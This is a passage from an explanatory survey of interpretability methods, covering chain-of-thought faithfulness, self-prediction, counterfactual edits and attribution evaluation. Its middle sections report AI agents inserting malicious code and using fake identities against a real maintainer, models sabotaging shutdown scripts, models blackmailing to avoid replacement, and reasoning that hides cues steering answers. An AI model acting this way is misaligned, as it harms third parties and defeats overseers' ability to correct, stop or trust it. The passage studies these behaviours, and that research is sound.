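| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% |

The small model went from always answering yes to answering correctly most of the time. The large model still answered no far too often, though its estimated probabilities separated the two groups better than its yes-or-no answers did.

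These improvements don't require the models to have special insight into themselves. The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B on claims about Llama. If a model could use information about itself that no outsider has, it should predict its own behavior better than the other model does, but neither did. An earlier study of the same two models found such an advantage in a narrower test with planted cues, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ.

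Training models to explain their behavior in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident claims about specific edits that often did not have the claimed effect.

### Do models mention what changed their answers?

Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and people often read it as an explanation of the answer. A planted cue offers a simple way to check. The experimenter asks a question with and without the cue, picks out the cases in which the cue changed the answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

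acknowledgment rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all answers that the cue changed

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known early test, by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts with the options rearranged so that the right one was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

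Newer models write much longer reasoning, but they still often fail to acknowledge cues that change their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added cues to prompts, including statements such as "the answer is C". When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public or that come from developers of such models, using 498 questions and six types of cue. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tested two more. The results vary enormously:

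| Model | Acknowledgment rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 2025 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (the lowest of 12) | 39.7% | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (the highest of 12) | 89.9% | Young |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | Jia and colleagues |

These rates are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different questions and different judges. Young judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

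The rate also depends on the type of cue. Across the 12 models, it was only 53.9% for cues in which the user stated an opinion. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A monitor that reads the reasoning could therefore catch most harmful hints and still miss most of what influenced the answers.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword can also appear in reasoning that mentions the cue without giving it as the reason for the answer. In any case, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the cue.

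Cue tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. One possible reason is that answers can vary by chance. If an answer would have changed anyway, the test may attribute the change to the cue, even though the cue had no influence for the reasoning to report. Young's 41,832 runs include one answer per model for each question without a cue and one with each of the six cues. Young used the least random setting, which reduces this problem. Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter test, taking ten answers with the cue and ten without, and counting the cue as influential only if it raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least 50 percentage points.

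Reading one conversation carefully is no substitute for this comparison. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when a model adapts its answers to the user's beliefs, each answer may seem coherent on its own. The problem shows only when someone changes the stated belief, asks the same question and compares the answers.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behavior

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use this comparison to train models. Their method rewards reasoning that lets another model, the simulator, predict what would happen without the cue:

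1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Show the simulator the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the answer to the second question.
3. If the simulator gets it wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the influence of the cue. Try up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Train the model towards the reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from the reasoning that didn't.
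5. Repeat the whole process for up to six rounds.

The training does not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which their husband had said he was saving, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but in its reasoning it first argued that the act was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust the answer to match the user's view.

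Hase and Potts measure success with this score:

score = √(share of influenced answers the simulator detects × share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears)

A simulator that labeled every answer as influenced by the cue would detect all the influenced answers but misclassify all the others, so it would score zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points in the researchers' summary, and by 31 to 48 points on their four main sets of questions. On one set, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to attribute every answer to the cue.

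The researchers also tried several prompts on Qwen3-235B without training it, including one that told it exactly how they would test its reasoning. The best prompt scored 25 points lower than training did.

They also trained models on more general questions, where the second question might ask for the least instead of the most, or replace a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases. The simulator's predictions improved by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four sets, this gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning.

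The figures of 35 and 2 are on different scales, so the first gain isn't 17 times the second. The simulator also started higher on the general questions, where it was typically right about 75% of the time. But that left plenty of room for improvement, so the second result is still disappointing.

The training also failed to generalize to cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. Training on cues didn't help with the general questions, nor did training on the general questions help with cues. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues trained on many natural behaviors and got better predictions about cues as well. Variety in the training data may explain the difference, although their models had to answer a direct question about an edit,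 which is easier than mentioning every influence unprompted.

### Edits that models propose themselves

A user can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. When asked what change would have led to a different prediction, it might say that it would have predicted low risk at 110. The user can easily test this by entering the new number in a fresh conversation, where the earlier prediction can't influence the answer.

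As the section on minimal edits explained, nobody can normally confirm that an edit to the input of a large model is the smallest one that works. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a way around this. They reduced three datasets to between two and four features, such as age and education, and had each model make a prediction for every possible combination. With at most 1,936 combinations per dataset, they could look up the nearest one that gave the other answer. They then measured:

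excess distance = distance to the proposed edit − distance to the nearest edit that works

An excess distance of 1 would be the full span of the dataset.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for any edit that would change the prediction, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid one every time. But its average excess distances were 0.16 for income predictions, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To get a house above the price threshold, o3 proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an edit is certain to work, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the threshold is.

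When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models made the opposite mistake. Only about 40% of o3's edits were valid, though the valid ones had an excess distance of just 0.01 to 0.02. Averaged over seven models, validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The models found an edit of exactly the smallest size in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9% with the first instruction. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

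Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed with every wording, so inconsistent predictions do not explain these failures. The failed small edits are the more dangerous kind, because a patient might be told that a slight drop in blood pressure would change the prediction when it wouldn't.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got more encouraging results with text. They asked ten models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The same model then had to edit the text slightly so that its own answer would change. These are the shares of edits that worked, averaged over three ways of asking:

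| Models compared | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion and 70 billion weights | 4.2% and 89.3% | 19.8% and 88.5% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights | 12.4% and 87.3% | 51.4% and 93.6% |

Each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion weights, and they judged edits by minimality as well as validity. Kalyvas and colleagues checked only that the edited text stayed close to the original, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. The example edit in their prompts replaces nearly every critical word of a one-sentence review with praise, although replacing fewer might have been enough.

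A successful edit also doesn't prove that a model can predict its own behavior. Any competent writer can turn a negative review into one that most classifiers will label positive. The exact income at which a particular model changes its prediction is much harder to guess from general knowledge. Researchers could test whether successful edits depend on self-knowledge by running each model's edits through the other models. If the edits worked equally well on those models, they would show what makes a review positive rather than anything specific to the model that wrote them.

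Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the decisive words first and then change only those. The resulting edits were usually closer to the original and matched the words that people had marked as important. Compared with the basic instruction, the share of edits that worked rose in 11 of 20 cases and fell in nine. The researchers conclude that listing the words first made the edits look better while making them less faithful. Their results are mixed overall, but they support this concern for the three largest Qwen models, for which the share fell on both tasks.

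### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

An agent is a model that acts, for example by running programs or browsing the web. Its behavior can depend on a long series of earlier steps, so a good probe restarts the agent from a recorded situation, changes one fact and compares how often it takes a certain action with and without the change.

A cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in late July 2026 is a good candidate for such a replay. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The incident was discovered during tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), there were 19 unsanctioned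 actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. The agents' efforts to insert the code failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

The agents may have attacked because they treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. If so, telling them that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the test should make attacks less common. Researchers could test this by replaying an agent's run from just before the attack, with and without that statement, and comparing the attack rates.

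A clear drop in the attack rate would suggest that a mistaken belief about the target contributed to the attacks. If the rate stayed the same, the agent might attack whether or not its target is real, or it might disregard the statement as part of the test. Adding more statements couldn't settle this, because the agent might disregard those too.

Interviewing a model would not substitute for a replay, because the model might say that such an attack would be harmful and still carry it out during a task.

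Anthropic described four similar incidents in September 2026. In those tests, the prompt said Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A natural test is to remove the false statement from the prompt and see whether the attacks stop. If they did, the statement would have been a cause, but this would not explain why the model ignored signs that it was wrong.

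### Does a clearer instruction remove resistance to shutdown?

In 2025, two groups edited the same prompt and disagreed about what the result meant. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, had several models solve a series of math problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown program and carried on.

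Palisade then tried stronger instructions, listed in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. One asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. Another said it must do so, and the strongest added, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same setting in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model often described the warning as part of a puzzle. They compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real task is to take the key without ending the game.

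They made two changes to the prompt. When they stated explicitly that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. When they removed the conflict by asking for a shutdown only after the task, the models complied perfectly. They conclude that unclear instructions can explain the behavior in this setting without assuming a drive to survive. They don't rule out such a drive, but they consider this setting too confounded to provide good evidence of one.

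*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports Palisade's later experiments, which covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish a simple task. Their behavior depended on the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect, but also on its position. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain this difference, since the wording was the same.

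The two groups disagree partly about whether any resistance remains. Different wordings could explain this, since "a clearer instruction" can mean many edits. The number of trials also matters, because a model that never resists in 100 trials could still have a true resistance rate as high as about 3%, or about 3,000 cases in 100,000.

The rest of the disagreement is about what the edits can prove. Critics commenting on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argued that a model might avoid shutdown because staying on is useful for almost any task, yet still give more weight to an explicit order. A clearer order would then stop the resistance without removing the reasoning behind it. Both explanations predict the same result, so this edit can't show which is right.

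One author replied that resisting in order to finish the current task is different from wanting to survive whatever the task. The author considers the first much less worrying because people can control it by stating their priorities. The critics answered that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt, and that the first kind of reasoning is already dangerous if a capable model repeats it in every new task.

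Removing the conflict is a more informative edit, because a general drive to survive should cause some resistance even after the task is done. The models always complied, which counts against a strong drive of that kind, at least in this setting. As counterevidence, one commenter cited an experiment by Anthropic in which most models, acting as a company's assistant, used blackmail to avoid replacement. They did so even without an explicit goal and when the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

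Another commenter proposed giving a model its goal through training instead of the prompt, then testing whether it still allows a shutdown. One of the post's authors expected more resistance in that case.

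## How can one tell whether a probe's answer is right?

Some answers are easy to check. If a probe's answer is that deleting "superb" changes a classifier's output, one query can confirm it. Attribution scores are harder to check because they summarize many outputs and nobody knows the network's real reasons. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a paradox: checking an explanation requires exact knowledge of the model's behavior, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

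Human judgment is a poor test of whether a probe's answer is right. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes cars partly by the road. A correct map of what the classifier relies on highlights the road, but a grader who compares the map with the outline of the car will mark it down. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) add in *Unifying VXAI* that when an explanation looks odd, people can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault.

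Researchers have therefore developed indirect tests of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on such tests, which they sorted into 41 groups, but found no agreed standard.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common tests remove units in order of importance. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two of them together with RISE. The deletion test works like this:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
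2. Remove them a few at a time, most important first, and run the network after each step.
3. Average the outputs over all the steps. This is the area under the deletion curve.

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a low average is better. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a high average is better.

According to the German research center DFKI, the deletion test checks whether the top-ranked units are necessary for the output, and the insertion test checks whether they are sufficient. Different rankings can score best on the two tests, as the invented scores for "Not bad, fun" show. Removing one word at a time ties "not" and "bad" for first place (I list "not" first), while the Shapley values rank "fun" above "bad".

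| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, fun | 3, −2, 2, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1 |
| not, fun, bad | 3, −2, −4, 0 | −0.75 | 0, 0, −2, 3 | 0.25 |

The Shapley ranking comes out ahead on the deletion test but behind on the insertion test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the tests would be equivalent if deletion started with the least important unit and both used the same replacement value, because both would then run the network on the same altered inputs.

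In practice, deletion and insertion usually use different replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant color for deletion and a blurred photograph for insertion. On a plain background, the network might classify an inserted oval region as a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem, but it also raises every method's insertion score. They didn't use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

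Many of the altered images are off-distribution, and the output may fall for that reason. Some methods produce stranger images than others, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that this greatly affects how fast the output falls. A method can therefore do well in the deletion test partly because removing the pixels it selects produces strange images.

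Researchers can also optimize for the test itself. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with the best possible insertion curves. Adding one pixel at a time to a 224-by-224 photograph takes 50,176 steps, so they estimated the average output from randomly chosen steps. By their formula, 200 steps put the estimate within 0.1 of the true average at least 96% of the time, for outputs between 0 and 1. Their maps also did well in several other tests. But *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the pixels kept at each step were enough to produce the output along that particular sequence of images.

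### When the method and the test remove units in the same way

Suppose a method scores each patch of a photograph by covering it with grey and measuring the drop in the network's output. If the test also covers one patch at a time with grey and compares the drop with the score, the method will get a perfect grade, because the test only repeats the method's own queries.

Less obvious forms of this circularity are common. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses Value Zeroing, which scores units by the effect of setting them to zero. In theory, no other method should beat it in a deletion test that measures the change in probability. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken this advantage. Sarpong and Commey describe a completeness test that integrated gradients and the Shapley value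 pass because their formulas force the scores to add up.

Using a different replacement value in the test avoids the circularity, but a score can then do badly without being wrong. Cai and colleagues argue that most attribution scores have meaning only relative to their replacement value. A score based on black patches measures the effect of black patches, which may differ from the effect of blurred ones. *POMELO* found that each method tended to do best when tested with its own replacement value. I think the fairest comparison uses several replacement values, including one that none of the methods uses.

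### Removing units and retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to separate the effects of lost information and unfamiliar images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, so the unfamiliarity of the altered images must have caused most of the original drop.

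Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which they formally published in 2019, uses this idea to grade attribution methods:

1. Calculate an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
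4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A better method should lower the new network's accuracy more. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (a version of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than choosing pixels at random or using a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared by averaging their squares and VarGrad by calculating their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did not beat random choice.

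Because ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels, it tests a different network from the one that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been unimportant, or the new network may have learned to use the same information from other pixels that the original network ignored.

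Cai and colleagues identify another reason why ROAR might underrate good methods. A feature can be evidence for the right class and still get a negative score because it is stronger evidence for another class. Suppose a network initially assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "kite" and "parachute". A piece of colored fabric raises the internal score for "kite" by 1 and the one for "parachute" by 2. The probability of "kite" falls to 0.27, so the fabric gets a negative attribution score for "kite". ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first and leaves the fabric in place, so the new network can learn to recognize kites by it.

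One proposed test keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so a good method gives high accuracy. With 90% of the pixels removed, integrated gradients gave over 20% higher accuracy in this test than in ROAR, which suggests that it had found pixels that mattered. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels, but found that this separated the methods much less clearly than removing them did.

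The choice of replacement value still matters after retraining. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced the ROAD test, compared four versions of integrated gradients after retraining. With a fixed replacement value, the version combined with SmoothGrad ranked worst when the most important pixels were removed first, but best when the least important pixels were removed first. Estimating the missing pixels from their neighbors and adding a little noise made it rank best in both cases. This makes the test more consistent, but it doesn't prove that the SmoothGrad version is the most faithful.

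*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect with ROAR. Smoothing its own maps raised their performance to about the level of the two best methods, although smoothing adds no new information about the network. That paper used small images because ROAR takes so much computation. Cai and colleagues reduce the computation by retraining only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, their method was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

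### Randomizing the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this principle. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they trained a network to memorize shuffled labels for the training images and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

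Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked very much like the output of an edge detector. A person seeing a neat outline of a bird could easily mistake it for evidence that the network had recognized the bird.

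The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of the bird remained visible after they randomized many layers, and the sizes of the scores stayed similar. But the signs changed almost immediately, so the rank correlation between the signed scores dropped to about zero. Many published maps show only the sizes, which hides the sign changes.

Passing shows only that a method responds to the weights or the labels, not that its scores are right. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would pass too. Probes that use only queries should usually pass, because they calculate their scores from the network's outputs.

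Failing the check is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. If a photograph contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object's edges. The researchers therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed.

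### Testing on models whose reasons researchers already know

The most direct check is to test a method on a model simple enough to understand without it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on two kinds of classifier trained on book and DVD reviews, a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression (a weighted sum of a few words, converted into a probability). They limited both to at most ten words per review and let LIME name up to ten. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers used.

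A simpler method removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. It did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word from a review often had no effect on their output.

This is good evidence that LIME works in easy cases. But logistic regression is close to the kind of sum that LIME fits, and a network that reads whole sentences is much more complicated than either classifier. The percentage also measures only whether LIME named the right words, not whether it scored them correctly.

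Newer benchmarks use more varied models. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small, purpose-built networks, so researchers can derive the correct scores from each network's formula. These scores still depend on the blank input, and the definition of a correct score can bring back the circularity. For example, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined the correct score for each part of their artificial birds as the drop in output when that part is missing, which is also what occlusion is meant to measure.

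*AGOP-IxG* (2026) benchmarked attribution methods on artificial tables of data and found that none was best under all conditions. It therefore recommends that software let users choose the method and see how accurate it was in tests.

Researchers can also create cases where the right answer is "nothing in particular". *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used a setting in which neither particular words nor their positions should have helped the model predict the label. If a method still consistently favors certain words or positions there, the preference comes from the method.

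*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that a faithfulness score near zero could mean either that the method is bad or that the test can't detect faithfulness. To find out which, the researchers took sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and deleted that word, since a second one would still carry the sentiment. If the test misses an effect in these pairs of original and edited sentences, a low score on ordinary text is not evidence against the method.

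### How much do methods disagree?

Different methods often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the numbers themselves weren't comparable between methods.

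Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients. One of their measures was:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists ÷ k

On a news classifier, most pairs of explanation methods agreed on the rank of less than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large segments, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. How much the methods disagree seems to depend heavily on the size of the units they score.

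These measures need a comparison with chance. One of the datasets describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the researchers compared each method's top five. Two random lists of five would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average and never below 0.6, so a high value on this dataset is weak evidence that two methods agree.

In a follow-up study, data scientists and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which one to rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

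Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also showed that developers can train a model so that different methods agree more about it. Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong, so users need to work out which one, if any, answers their question.

### An impossibility theorem

Some of the best-known methods may do no better than chance on two common questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a blank input (or from the average over a set of inputs). It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated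 gradients have both properties.

A refused loan applicant wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray wants to know whether a small change in that feature would affect the output at all.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then forces the score to be f(x) − f(blank). Suppose that the blank value is 0, the real value is 2, and there are four possible models (these examples are invented):

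| Model | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | Score at 2 | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Output falls |

A, B and C all get the same score, so one cannot tell from the score whether the output will move or in which direction. D gets a score of zero although its output is sensitive to the feature. The theorem extends this to any number of features. It assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as a neural network could, and that the blank input or the comparison data include values outside the small range in question.

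The theorem describes the worst case. It means that SHAP scores alone can't guarantee a better result than guessing, not that SHAP is wrong about half of all networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but were also close to guessing on images.

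Some people do use these scores to answer such questions. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Model D shows that a value near zero doesn't imply no effect.

Three cases escape the theorem. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behavior correctly. If the change is small enough, the plain gradient gives the right answer. And anyone can simply make the change and query the model. For a single feature, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the chance that n random queries will detect a sensitive model:

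chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

Here δ is the size of the change in the feature, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L limits how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features that may change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, getting a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. This is feasible for many models, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

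The theorem doesn't directly cover deleting a word, since a word is either present or absent. But the same mismatch can occur with deletion, as it did for the Shapley value of "bad" in "Not bad, fun".

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two features carry almost the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking of the features will then change from model to model, so any fixed ranking will be wrong about some of them. One ranking can be faithful to all the models only if it leaves the two features unranked. This matters to someone who wants a lasting statement about the data, but much less to someone studying one particular network.

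### Do explanations help people?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

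| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The flaw was also well suited to LIME, because snow occupies its own patches of the picture and is easy to recognize.

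In another experiment, crowd workers without machine learning expertise compared two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. The classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" scored 94.0% on the usual test but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other scored 88.6% on the usual test and 69.0% on the new pages. Someone who looked only at the usual test would have chosen the worse classifier. The workers, who saw explanations of up to six posts, were generally good at picking the better one. They did best with LIME's explanations, but those from the simpler word-removal method also worked well.

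Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. After three rounds, it did much better on the new web pages, and each version took less than 11 minutes of work.

Later studies are less encouraging. Krishna and colleagues cite one by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misunderstood popular explanation tools and couldn't use them effectively to find faults. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that models designed to be easy to understand can make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes. Dembinsky and colleagues describe evidence that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. This is especially concerning because a developer can build a model so that probes like LIME and SHAP report harmless reasons for its outputs.

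These results don't necessarily contradict the husky study. Its students had relevant training, looked at a small set of pictures, and answered questions that prompted them to look for a flaw. A busy user who sees a plausible list of words has less reason to be suspicious.

Trust is also a poor measure of success, since a good explanation should increase trust in a good model and reduce it in a bad one. Researchers learn more when they measure counterfactual simulatability by asking people to predict the model's output on altered inputs, because they can check every prediction by querying the model.

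## What do changed inputs leave unknown about the inside of a network?

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. Suppose two very small networks each take the numbers a and b and return the larger one:

Network A: b + max(0, a − b)

Network B: a + max(0, b − a)

The part beginning with "max" is the activity of the network's only neuron. For the input (3, 1), this activity is 2 in network A and 0 in network B, but both networks return 3. The two formulas are equal for all values of a and b, so nobody can tell the networks apart from their outputs alone. An experimenter with access to the neuron can tell them apart by setting it to zero, which lowers A's output from 3 to 1 and leaves B's at 3.

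In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) likewise separate what a network has learned from how it works. In their example from particle physics, a network had to distinguish a signal from background data. Giving it extra quantities calculated from the laws of physics hardly improved its performance, while removing that information from the data ruined it. The network had evidently worked out the quantities for itself, but the experiment did not show how.

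### Copying activity from one run into another

Activation patching applies the logic of controlled pairs to the inside of a network:

1. Run the network on one input of the pair and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on the other input and record the output.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activity of one component with the saved value. Later components then respond to the replacement.
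4. Compare the outputs from steps 2 and 3.

Here is the result of saving the neuron's activity for (1, 3) and copying it into the run for (3, 1):

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activity for (1, 3) | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron's activity for (3, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Normal output for (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Output for (3, 1) after the copy | 1 | 5 |

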